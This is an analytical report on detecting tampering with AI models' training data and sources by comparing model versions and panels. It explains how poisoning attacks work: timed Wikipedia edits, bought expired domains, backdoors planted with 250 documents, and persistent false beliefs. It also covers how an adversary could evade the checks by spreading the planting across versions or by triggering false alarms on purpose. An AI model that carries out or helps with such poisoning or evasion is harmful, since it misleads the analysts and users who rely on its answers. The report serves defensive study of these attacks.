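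The calculation assumes that, without tampering, answers about the frontier district would have changed about as much as answers about the others. I expect this assumption to be weakest where the ministry needs it most, because a district that attracts the ministry's attention probably attracts honest journalists too. The comparison districts should therefore have had a similar amount of recent coverage. An adversary could also hide the difference by falsifying the history of the comparison districts, although this requires much more false material. If the shift in those districts rose to 30%, the excess would drop to 5 points.

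### When an older version cannot help

Some older models guess when they should decline. Pęzik and colleagues told every model to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. On questions about events after the last measured drop in each model's knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the time, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% and Google's small Gemma 3 4B 13%. An old version may therefore invent an answer about this week's mobilisation, and the analyst could mistake the resulting disagreement for a sign of tampering.

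An older version also doesn't help if the falsehood was planted before both cutoffs, because both versions may then repeat it. The ministry usually doesn't know when the planting began, so agreement between the versions doesn't show that sources on the subject are free of tampering.

If the vendor built the newer version by training the older one further, the newer version may retain falsehoods the older one learned. Vendors also release new versions with little new knowledge. Meta released Llama 3.1 70B in July 2024 and Llama 3.3 70B that December, but stated a December 2023 cutoff for both. Pęzik and colleagues measured drops in the same two months for both models. Comparing the two would reveal differences in fine-tuning but almost nothing about what anyone planted in 2024.

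Even when one model is trained from another, the two can behave quite differently. Mistral Small 3.2 answered only 15 of the questions about 2025, all incorrectly, and declined the rest. PLLuM, which another team made by training Mistral Small further, guessed more freely and earned full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues attribute such isolated successes to lucky guesses or grading errors.

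Retrieval also undermines the comparison. If both versions read today's web pages, both read the false history, and the older version's answers no longer reflect only what was published before the planting. The analyst therefore has to turn retrieval off, and the comparison can then detect only training-time tampering, not a forged notice in the feed.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

The method also depends on knowing when each version's information ends. Vendors usually state one date, but a model learns from many sources, and these can end at different times. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) defined a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that the model fits best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023, measured each model's perplexity on them, and took the month with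 the lowest perplexity as the effective cutoff.

For three early open models, including Pythia, the result matched the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia in their training data. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model fitted the versions from mid-2019 best. Cheng and colleagues searched that data and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in it came from before 2023.

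They identified two causes. New releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many builders use, include a lot of old text. Software for removing duplicates also misses many near-copies, such as two pages that differ only in spacing. Removing duplicates can even make a model's knowledge older. Pythia's training data deliberately included three copies of the recent Wikipedia text, and a version of Pythia trained without these repeats had an earlier effective cutoff.

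However, a model can contain text from after its effective cutoff. RedPajama fits 2019 best, but a false claim planted in Wikipedia in 2022 might still have reached it through the 2023 copy. To choose an older version that predates the suspected tampering, the analyst needs the latest date on which any text could have entered the model. For a model with public parameters, the release date is a safe upper limit. It is less dependable for a rented model, which the vendor can update after release.

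If most of the newer model's training text about a district predates the falsification, a few altered pages may not change its answer. This is less likely for an obscure district, since there may be hardly any older text about it.

The Wikipedia method requires a model's word probabilities, but the news questions of Pęzik and colleagues require only its answers, so the ministry could use similar questions on rented models. Their software searches for sharp drops in the scores. The table compares the results with the cutoff date the vendor states and the one the model gives when asked.

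| Model | Vendor's date | Model's answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |

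Asking a model for its cutoff is clearly unreliable. The GPT-3.5 Turbo row should worry the ministry most, because that model seems to have some knowledge of events up to about seven months after its stated cutoff. An analyst who trusted the vendor's date could use the model as a clean reference for something planted in January 2022, even though it might have been trained on the planted text.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier of two drops may mark the end of a first phase of training. This is possible, but at least twelve models from nine builders show a drop in February 2023, and it seems unlikely that so many builders ended a phase in the same month. A change in question difficulty, or in a web archive that the builders share, could explain at least some of the February drop. The ministry should therefore be careful about treating the date of a measured drop as the exact date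 when a model's data ended.

### When planted text enters the data

Developers who want Wikipedia's text generally use published copies of the whole encyclopaedia, since Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can time false edits to get into these copies, because the copying follows a predictable schedule. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but a false edit that is live when the page is copied stays in that copy permanently.

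The researchers used 18 months of Wikipedia's edit records to estimate how often a well-timed false edit would survive long enough to be copied. They made no false edits themselves. They found that about 32% of reversions took more than an hour, and conservatively estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia. They proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding edits back until trusted moderators have had time to revert the bad ones.

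Comparing models trained up to different dates works fairly well against this kind of tampering. The false text is added on a particular day, so a version trained on an earlier copy of the article won't have seen it, and the answer should change abruptly between versions. An analyst who checks only the live article will find the correct text and may dismiss the newer version's answer as an ordinary mistake. The article's edit history is more useful because it still lists the edit and the reversion.

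Carlini and colleagues describe a second attack, which makes a dataset's date less reliable. Some large datasets of captioned images are only lists of web addresses, and the people who use them download the images later. When a domain lapses, anyone can buy it and change the images that later users download. A dataset from 2021 can therefore supply images that somebody planted in 2024. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack.

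### What attackers can plant, and how long it lasts

The earlier claim that a few hundred samples suffice, whatever the size of the training set, rests partly on *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, with the aim of making the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

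One hundred poisoned documents failed to plant a backdoor, but 250 succeeded at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. An attacker might therefore need only a single short effort between two cutoffs to plant a backdoor in the newer version.

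But the temporal comparison would probably miss this backdoor, since the 40 questions about the frontier district are unlikely to contain the trigger. The experiments also covered only simple behaviour. Besides gibberish, the team taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, and in separate fine-tuning experiments they made models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. These results don't establish that 250 documents would make a model repeat a false history of army exercises, because true accounts would contradict that history, whereas almost no clean text shows what should follow a made-up trigger.

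Planted beliefs are closer to the ministry's problem. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned. The poisoned text was conversations in which an assistant favoured one product over another or made a false claim, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. It covered 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, and used no trigger. The team then fine-tuned the models on clean examples to make them helpful and safe, as a vendor would.

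The bias persisted, and the poisoned models favoured the attacker's choice more often than clean models did on questions that weren't in the planted text. Comparing versions could plausibly reveal the bias because it appears on ordinary questions. However, the test measured whether a model gave the false statement a higher probability than the true one, which is easier to achieve than making the model state the falsehood every time.

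At 0.1%, the attack also planted about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much text as the 250 documents in the later experiment. Zhang and colleagues tried smaller amounts only for the gibberish attack, so the minimum needed to plant a false belief is still unknown. They also did not train a successor from a poisoned model to see whether it inherited the belief.

Souly and colleagues kept training some of their language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned and clean text earlier. If a planted belief faded in the same way, an older version of a model could be the tampered one and its successor more accurate. An analyst therefore can't tell which version to believe just because they disagree.

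None of these experiments used an earlier version of a model to detect the poisoning. Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 saved models, which would allow a first test on planted beliefs. But the clean and poisoned models trained on largely the same text, so this test would leave out the ordinary changes that come from training on another year of text. A better experiment would start with one model with an early cutoff and train two successors on another year of text, adding planted claims for only one of them. Comparing the early model with the clean successor would measure how often the method raises a false alarm.

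### Slow planting and longer series

An adversary who expects the ministry to compare successive versions can spread the planting over several of them. In one of the hypothetical healthcare scenarios from Abtahi and colleagues, 200 to 500 people pose as patients over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms, which AI note-taking software copies into the medical records. The health system then retrains its models once on those records. All the false visits fall between two versions, so a comparison might still show a sudden change. If the system retrained every three months, the visits would be spread over four to six versions.

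The next table applies this to the frontier district, again with invented numbers. It gives the share of answers that describe autumn exercises as routine. The last two columns show how much more that share rose in the frontier district than in the comparison districts.

| Version | Frontier district | Comparison districts | Excess rise since previous version | Excess rise since version 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
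| 0 | 10% | 10% | – | – |
| 1 | 15% | 12.5% | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 7.5 points | 10 points |
| 3 | 25% | 7.5% | 7.5 points | 17.5 points |
| 4 | 30% | 12.5% | 0 points | 17.5 points |
| 5 | 35% | 10% | 7.5 points | 25 points |
| 6 | 40% | 12.5% | 2.5 points | 27.5 points |

If the ministry investigates only when the excess is above 10 points, comparing each version with the one before it never raises an alarm, but comparing each version with version 0 raises one at version 3. The archive helps only if it goes back far enough, since a version 0 from halfway through the campaign would already contain some of the false history.

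Planting documents at a steady rate may not produce the steady rise shown in the table. If 100 documents are too few for a backdoor and 250 are enough, an attacker who adds 50 documents per version might have no effect at first and then succeed within a version or two. Planted beliefs may not rise steadily either.

A longer series also shows how much answers normally vary from one version to the next, which a single pair cannot. It also narrows down the date of a sudden change. If answers jump between versions 3 and 4, the analyst can check edits and articles from the months between those two cutoffs. Real developments can also change the answers gradually, so it is best to ask about the distant past. The army may well have started new exercises this year, but answers about what it did in 2015 shouldn't keep changing.

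The comparison takes a modest number of model calls because the ministry needs to run it only when a new version comes out. With 240 questions and five answers to each, comparing two versions takes 2,400 calls and comparing a series of seven takes 8,400.

### Keeping old versions available

Keeping the old versions may be harder. Vendors withdraw old models, and a ministry that rents one then loses access. A vendor may also replace a model without changing the product name, so the ministry should record the exact version it used.

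Models with public parameters avoid this problem, because the ministry can store the files and run them on its own computers indefinitely. But an archived open model is less directly comparable to a rented one. If the two come from different developers, they will differ in training data and fine-tuning as well as in training cutoff date.

The ministry can also save several thousand of a rented model's answers about borders, treaties, armies and past exercises, and keep using them after the vendor withdraws the model. But somebody has to think of the right questions in advance, and a question about autumn exercises in one frontier district may not seem worth asking until troop trains appear.

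## How often models disagree when nothing is wrong

The ministry's three models will sometimes disagree even when every document in the feed is genuine and nobody has interfered with their training data. If this happens on one question in a hundred, a disagreement is worth investigating, but if it happens on one in five, almost every investigation will find nothing. Most rates researchers have measured are nearer to one in five, or higher.

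### Why models split on sound information

The simplest cause of disagreement is unequal ability. If model A answers 90% of questions correctly and model B answers 70%, they must differ on at least 20% of them. Equally able models can disagree too. If both are right 70% of the time, they may differ on anywhere from none to 60% of the questions, depending on how many errors they share.

Yang and Wang (2026) measured how often models disagree in *Benchmark Illusion*, using 12,032 multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines (MMLU-Pro) and 448 expert-level science questions (GPQA). Among models that scored above 60%, any two gave different answers to 16–38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17–32% of the GPQA questions. The prompts were fixed and randomness was turned off, so asking again would not have removed these disagreements. More accurate models have less room to disagree. Two models that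 are each right 95% of the time can differ on at most 10% of questions, but the ministry can't count on its models being that accurate about a neighbour's army.

Models also know different things. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested flagship models from Google and OpenAI on stock-index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When the web contained little about a fact, the models could neither give the answer nor recognise it. With more coverage they could recognise the correct answer but not produce it, and with still more they could do both. The amount of text about an obscure frontier district is probably close to one of these thresholds, so a little extra in one developer's training data would let that model answer while the others guess.

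Builders also differ in how readily their models decline to answer. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, a 2025 paper on fact-checking, tested five models, now old, on the same 61,514 claims. GPT-4o returned no verdict on 43% of them and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 10%. If "no verdict" counts as an answer, those two models must have differed on at least 32% of the claims. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gave models clinical questions with incomplete evidence and let them decide, ask for more information or defer. A Gemini and a GPT model chose different actions in 33.5% of cases, and a Qwen and a GPT model in 61.5%. The ministry's evidence is also nearly always incomplete. It could ignore disagreements between an answer and "cannot tell", but it would then miss any tampering that only made a model decline to answer.

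### A model's disagreement with itself

Some of what looks like disagreement between models is variation within each one. Suppose A answers "exercise" with probability *a* and B does so with probability *b*, and otherwise each answers "mobilisation". Two runs of A differ with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), and two runs of B with probability 2*b*(1 − *b*). One run of A differs from one run of B with probability

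*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*) = [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] + (*a* − *b*)².

The part in square brackets is the average of how often each model disagrees with itself. Only the last term comes from a difference between the models. If both models answer "exercise" 90% of the time, they will disagree 18% of the time even though they behave identically.

Asking each model five times and taking its most common answer reduces that 18% to 1.7%. This takes five times as many calls and makes some forgeries harder to detect. A forgery that changes C's answer on 30% of runs changes the majority of five only 16% of the time. Taking the majority tends to make a model more accurate, but an answer that a model keeps repeating can still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed repeated answers, 50 for each question, collected by 53 participants in a graduate course. On 77% of the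 GPQA entries, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise the president in an invented crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. Each model wrote 20 free-text answers to the same prompt, and software scored every pair from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In calibration tests, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, while changing the meaning but keeping the form gave 0.37. The researchers treated 0.25 or more as a sign of different meaning, and all five models produced scores that high. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, which scored 0.73, the first advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs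 and sending no more troops for now. The second advised spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use non-lethal force.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, reduced the variation, but the OpenAI models' answers still differed in meaning at 0.2 (the default is 1). At a temperature of 0, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning caused about as much variation as a temperature of 0.2 did, except in GPT-4, where it caused less. The ministry should therefore send every model exactly the same text, although two models may still react differently to the same phrase.

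These models are long out of date, but later ones had the same problem. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. They created 9,514 prompts by varying the country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure, then ran each prompt five times.

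| Decision | Options | Pairs of models with significantly different choices, out of 28 | Prompts on which a model gave the same answer five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far to escalate a crisis | 5 | 27 | 43% |
| Whether to cooperate on arms control | 2 | 10 | 65% |
| How strongly to oppose another state's nuclear programme | 3 | 5 | 63% |
| Whether to seek nuclear weapons | 2 | 0 | 99% |

The third column compares the models with each other, and the fourth compares each model with itself. Neither shows how often a panel of models would disagree, because two models can choose each option at the same overall rate and still differ on individual prompts. In some cases, though, the rates give a minimum. GLM declined to cooperate on arms control in 72% of its answers and ERNIE in about 41%, so a check comparing one answer from each would have found them disagreeing at least about 31% of the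 time.

Models varied widely in how often they repeated their own answers. Gemini gave the same answer all five times on 72% of escalation prompts, while DeepSeek did so on 25%. On about a quarter of the escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Option order explains part of this, since Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options on every run. On arms control prompts, Llama picked the second option listed 65% of the time.

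On some tasks, changing the model reduces agreement less than one might expect. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measures agreement within and between models on a single scale of excess agreement. GPT-5.4 scored 0.272 against a second run of itself, 0.248 against itself with a paraphrased prompt, and 0.203 against Claude Opus 5. Two human readers scored 0.040 against each other. Agreement between the two models was about three-quarters of GPT-5.4's agreement with itself, so much of the baseline disagreement in a panel of those two would come from ordinary variation within each model.

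### Rates by kind of question

Models disagree most on questions that have no settled answer. In the MEDLEY demonstrator, a medical panel of more than 30 models, agreement on the leading diagnosis was 48% for a case of dementia with Lewy bodies, 53% for a kidney disease called IgA nephropathy, and 95% for cases of sarcoidosis and Behçet's disease. The average over the twelve cases was 74%. The kidney case produced 58 alternative diagnoses. No case was unanimous, so an alarm that fired on any dissent would have fired on all twelve, although nobody had tampered with anything. Abtahi and colleagues also found ten models that matched the consensus less than 30% of the time. Including any one of them in a panel would set off such an alarm on most questions.

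The models in the demonstrator could agree strongly without finding the underlying disease. In all five cases with agreement of 85% or more, the leading diagnosis differed from the disease in the case's title. In the sarcoidosis case it was heart failure, which could be a complication of sarcoidosis, but in the case of Wilson's disease, a disorder of copper metabolism, it was post-traumatic stress disorder. Abtahi and colleagues present the cases only as an illustration, so the percentages are a poor guide to medicine in general.

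Larger panels split more often. *Revisiting Northrop Frye's Four Myths Theory with Large Language Models* (2026) describes six models that made 190 judgements about the roles of literary characters. Two models agreed 82% of the time on average, but all six agreed only 59.5% of the time. When three models choose between two answers, a split means that one model differs from the other two, so two of the three pairs disagree. The panel therefore splits one and a half times as often as an average pair disagrees. If pairs disagreed 18% of the time, the ministry's panel would split on 27% of questions.

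Average agreement can also hide a large difference between easy and hard questions. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five frontier models judged 100 moral dilemmas. Their overall agreement was 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they agreed much less on the hard dilemmas than on the easy ones. In the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), models' recommendations varied most on escalation and intervention, and several models gave different advice depending on which country they were advising. Models have also disagreed on work that a ministry might well delegate to them. Yang and Wang repeated a study of how Russian state television attributes good and bad economic news, using several models to classify the news reports. Some models reproduced the original finding, that officials are more likely to get credit for good news, while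 others suggested that officials are more likely to get blame for bad news.

Models disagree only slightly less often on factual claims. *Fact-check?* (2026) compares verdicts by Grok, the model on the social network X, with those of Perplexity, an AI search service. Perplexity agreed with Grok on 149 of the 177 claims Grok had called true and 142 of the 178 it had called false, so the two disagreed on 16% and 20%. These figures exclude posts that Perplexity could not resolve or on which Grok gave a mixed verdict.

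Models disagree less when they make forecasts. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models predicted 104 football matches so similarly that averaging their forecasts hardly improved on a typical single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. If the ministry asked models for a probability of mobilisation and set an alarm for large gaps between their answers, it would probably get few false alarms. But models that usually make the same errors may also give similar forecasts when a source is false.

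### What share of alarms is real

Let *π* be the share of questions with a tampered source, *d* the chance that the check fires on one of them, and *f* the chance that it fires on a question with sound sources. Bayes' rule gives the alarm precision:

P(tampered | alarm) = *πd* ÷ [*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*].

Suppose the ministry asks 10,000 questions a year, and an adversary has tampered with the sources for 10 of them. The check raises an alarm whenever the models disagree, which they do on 80% of the questions with tampered sources and 20% of the rest. It therefore raises 8 real alarms and 9,990 × 0.2 = 1,998 false ones, so only 0.4% of the 2,006 alarms are real.

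| False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | Real alarms a year | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,998 | 8 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 500 | 8 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 8 | 7.4% |
| 0.08% | 8 | 8 | 50% |

Detecting more cases barely improves precision. If the check caught all ten cases at a false-alarm rate of 20%, precision would rise only to 0.5%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be *πd*/(1 − *π*), or 0.08%, which is 1/200 of the lowest disagreement rate Yang and Wang measured.

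An alarm is still useful when the false alarm rate is 20%, since it multiplies the odds of tampering by *d*/*f*, which is 4. But it raises them only from 1:999 to 4:999. If the panel agrees, the chance of tampering falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,000. This improvement is modest and depends on the assumption that the check detects 80% of tampering.

The result also depends heavily on how common tampering is, which the ministry doesn't know. During a border crisis, perhaps one question in 20 about the neighbour's army has a tampered source. An alarm would then be right 17% of the time with a false-alarm rate of 20%, and 81% of the time with a rate of 1%. It makes sense to focus most of the effort on questions an adversary has a reason to influence.

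Computer security faced this problem much earlier. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered software that searches network logs for break-ins. He imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, or 100,000 events of ten records each, and assumed that two of those events were intrusions. If the software caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one innocent event in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson compared the lower rate with published tests and found that several detectors raised false alarms 10 to 1,000 times too often to meet it. His base rates were guesses, but over a wide range of base rates, false alarms still limit such a system more than missed intrusions do.

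Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, so he relied on research about operators of power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. It suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. This evidence is indirect, since the operators were watching machinery, not judging advice about a foreign army. Axelsson also expected staff to start ignoring alarms when few of them were real, even if there were few enough to investigate. The ministry's 2,006 alarms come to about eight per working day, which one or two people could handle. But they would complete about 250 searches for each real case, and the last search would probably be less careful than the first. Adversaries could exploit this habit, and could cause false alarms on purpose to encourage it. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should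 tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

### Different thresholds for different topics

The ministry could set its alarm threshold separately for each topic. Suppose 6,000 of its questions ask for plain facts, with a baseline disagreement rate of 2%, and 4,000 ask for judgements, with a rate of 47%. The overall rate is then the 20% in the example. If the ministry ignores disagreements on the judgement questions, false alarms fall from 1,998 to about 120. If tampering affects both kinds of question equally, the check catches about 5 of the 10 cases instead of 8, and precision rises to about 4%. An adversary who learns of the rule will target the judgement questions.

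Another option is to require more dissent before the alarm fires. With the six models that judged literary characters, an alarm triggered by any dissent would have fired on 40.5% of questions. Triggering it only when fewer than four models agreed would have cut that to 16.3%. The stricter threshold removes fewer false alarms than it would if models dissented independently, because disagreement is concentrated on hard questions, where several models dissent together. Independent models with the same average agreement between pairs would have split three against three on about 1.5% of questions, but these six did so on 5.8%. A stricter threshold also misses any forgery that changes only one model's answer, which is the case the check handles best.

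If the panel raises no false alarms on *n* sound questions, the ministry can be about 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 0.08%, it needs 3,750 sound questions without a false alarm for each topic that has its own threshold. The results of Jensen and colleagues suggest that even one topic may be too broad for a single threshold. On average, their models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of escalation answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

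### Judging each pair by its own history

Disagreement between two models that almost always agree is stronger evidence of tampering than disagreement between two that often differ. Suppose models A and B have disagreed on 2% of past questions about troop movements, and A and C on 15%. If tampering would make either pair disagree 80% of the time, a disagreement between A and B multiplies the odds of tampering by 40, while one between A and C multiplies them by about 5.

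But under this rule the ministry would probably dismiss its original warning, since C was the model that answered "mobilisation". The member with the most false alarms may also be the most valuable. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) reports that in forecasts for a 2025 tournament, Grok 4 was only third in accuracy but was the hardest member of the group to replace, because its forecasts correlated least with the others'. If a panel discounts its most independent member, it loses the model most likely to give a different answer when the others all repeat a falsehood.

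The history also goes out of date whenever a vendor replaces a model, and it may contain old tampering. Axelsson warned that an attacker can gradually teach a system of this kind to treat malicious activity as normal. If someone had been feeding C false reports for a year, the ministry's records would show C as a model that often disagrees.

### Waiting for more evidence

The ministry can track the panel's answers to many questions that depend on the same source, rather than investigate every disagreement. The operations-research article *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a related approach to break-ins, using "waiting-time policies" instead of responding to every signal.

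Suppose the panel splits on 80% of questions that rely on a tampered source and on 20% of questions that rely on a sound one. Each split multiplies the odds of tampering by 4, and each agreement divides them by 4. The ministry keeps a score for a local newspaper, adding a point for a split and subtracting one for an agreement. If one source in 1,000 is tampered with, a score of +5 brings the odds to about even, because 4⁵ is 1,024. A tampered source reaches that score after eight or nine questions on average. The chance that a sound source ever reaches it is (0.2/0.8)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. By flagging sources that reach +5, the ministry gets a precision of about 50% without lowering its baseline disagreement.

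This helps much more than the other remedies, but it rests on generous assumptions. The calculation treats the splits as independent, but a newspaper that covers a confusing subject may cause a run of them without any tampering. It also assumes that the tampering affects every question. If somebody planted one false article in an honest newspaper and only a tenth of the questions touched on it, the panel would split on 26% of questions instead of 20%. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the ministry would need more than 400 questions to have about a 50% chance of detecting that difference. The ministry also can't wait for eight more questions about the same source if it has to advise on the mobilisation tonight.

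### Asking only narrow factual questions

Models may answer narrower questions more consistently. In the Taiwan Strait exercise, their answers varied less when the prompt described a particular incident, a misfire that caused casualties, and asked how to respond. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that the narrower prompt left fewer reasonable recommendations, but they didn't test this.

Giving models a short list of options doesn't ensure consistent answers. Jensen and colleagues gave models two options on both arms control and the pursuit of nuclear weapons, yet self-agreement was 65% on one and 99% on the other. The list may also leave out the answer a model would otherwise give. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. If the ministry offers only "mobilisation"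 and "exercise", two models that would both answer "limited call-up" may choose differently because neither option fits.

Models can also disagree often on factual subjects, as Grok and Perplexity did 16–20% of the time. The closest result to a 1% baseline in these studies came from the decision whether to seek nuclear weapons, where nearly every model gave the same answer every time. The ministry has little reason to ask a panel about something so settled.

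Narrow questions can also miss tampering. A forged notice might leave every individual answer true and still change the overall assessment. For instance, it could describe a real but minor call-up in language that suggests preparation for war. The models might agree that reservists have received orders, that trains are running and that a road is closed, so the check would raise no warning even if the ministry drew the wrong conclusion from all three.

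Another weakness of yes-or-no questions is that they may miss tampering done during training. Davidson and colleagues trained open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts and then on new versions with different answers. The models gave the new answer to open questions but, when asked whether a particular answer was correct, accepted both the new one and the old one. If planted text affects C the same way, C might name the frontier district when asked where the army exercises, yet answer "yes", as A and B do, when asked whether the army exercises elsewhere. The analyst can ask both kinds of question, but the open one will bring back some of the false alarms that the yes-or-no one was meant to avoid.

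## Why separately built models make the same mistakes

Models that disagree on a quarter of questions may still be too similar to check one another. The check works only if, when one model gives a wrong answer, another gives a different one. If all three of the ministry's models give the same wrong answer, there is no alarm. This happens fairly often even when nobody has tampered with anything. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, both that an answer is right and that the sources behind it are clean.

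### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

The experiment that undermined the case for N-version programming is a simple example of the problem. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

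The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the cases. But they failed on the same cases far more often than independent programs would have, and on some cases eight failed at once. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the faults and concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would not have done much to reduce these shared failures.

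Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how this can happen without any contact between the programmers. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let *θ*(*x*) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input *x*, and let *p* be the average of *θ* over the inputs. Two programs chosen at random both fail with probability

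E[*θ*²] = *p*² + Var(*θ*).

If the models failed independently, the probability that both fail would be *p*², with no variance added. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice joint failures are always more common than independence predicts.

The same arithmetic applies to models. Suppose 90% of the ministry's questions are easy, and each model gets 2% of them wrong, while 10% are hard, and each model gets 70% of those wrong. Each model's overall error rate is 8.8%. If errors were independent, two models would both be wrong on 0.8% of questions, but here they are both wrong on 4.9%. All three are wrong on 3.4%, about 50 times the rate under independence. Adding models doesn't help with the hard questions, because most of the new models will get them wrong too.

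Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from the reference, so eight programs that failed together may have produced eight different outputs. Comparing those outputs would have revealed a problem. The ministry instead needs to know how often models give the *same* wrong answer.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this on more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, had 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

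| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | If wrong models chose at random | Pairs above the random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% | 97.5% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% | 100% |

The random rate is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, whereas HELM's have four.

These results are compatible with the high rates of disagreement that Yang and Wang measured. The middle column shows the results for two hypothetical models that each answer 750 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, are both wrong on 150, and choose the same wrong option on 60% of those 150. The last column shows the results if their errors were independent and they picked wrong options at random.

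| Outcome | Shared errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 650 | 562 |
| Only one right | 200 | 375 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 60 | 42 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 90 | 21 |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 12% | 4% |

The models with shared errors disagree on 26% of the questions, well within Yang and Wang's range, but when they agree, they are wrong one time in eight. The ministry would get many false alarms and still miss many errors.

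Random choice is a weak baseline, as Kim and colleagues partly acknowledge. Two models with little in common may still pick the same wrong option because the question makes it more tempting than the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, estimated for each question from how often other models' wrong answers coincide. This is a better test of whether two particular models are unusually alike. The distinction matters little to the ministry, because the check gives no warning whether the models share a flaw or the question misleads them all.

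Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with their own. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65. This is probably somewhat inflated, because any mistake in a human rating counts as an error for every model. They then simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the 20% may have deserved to be rejected, but the models' opinions clearly weren't independent.

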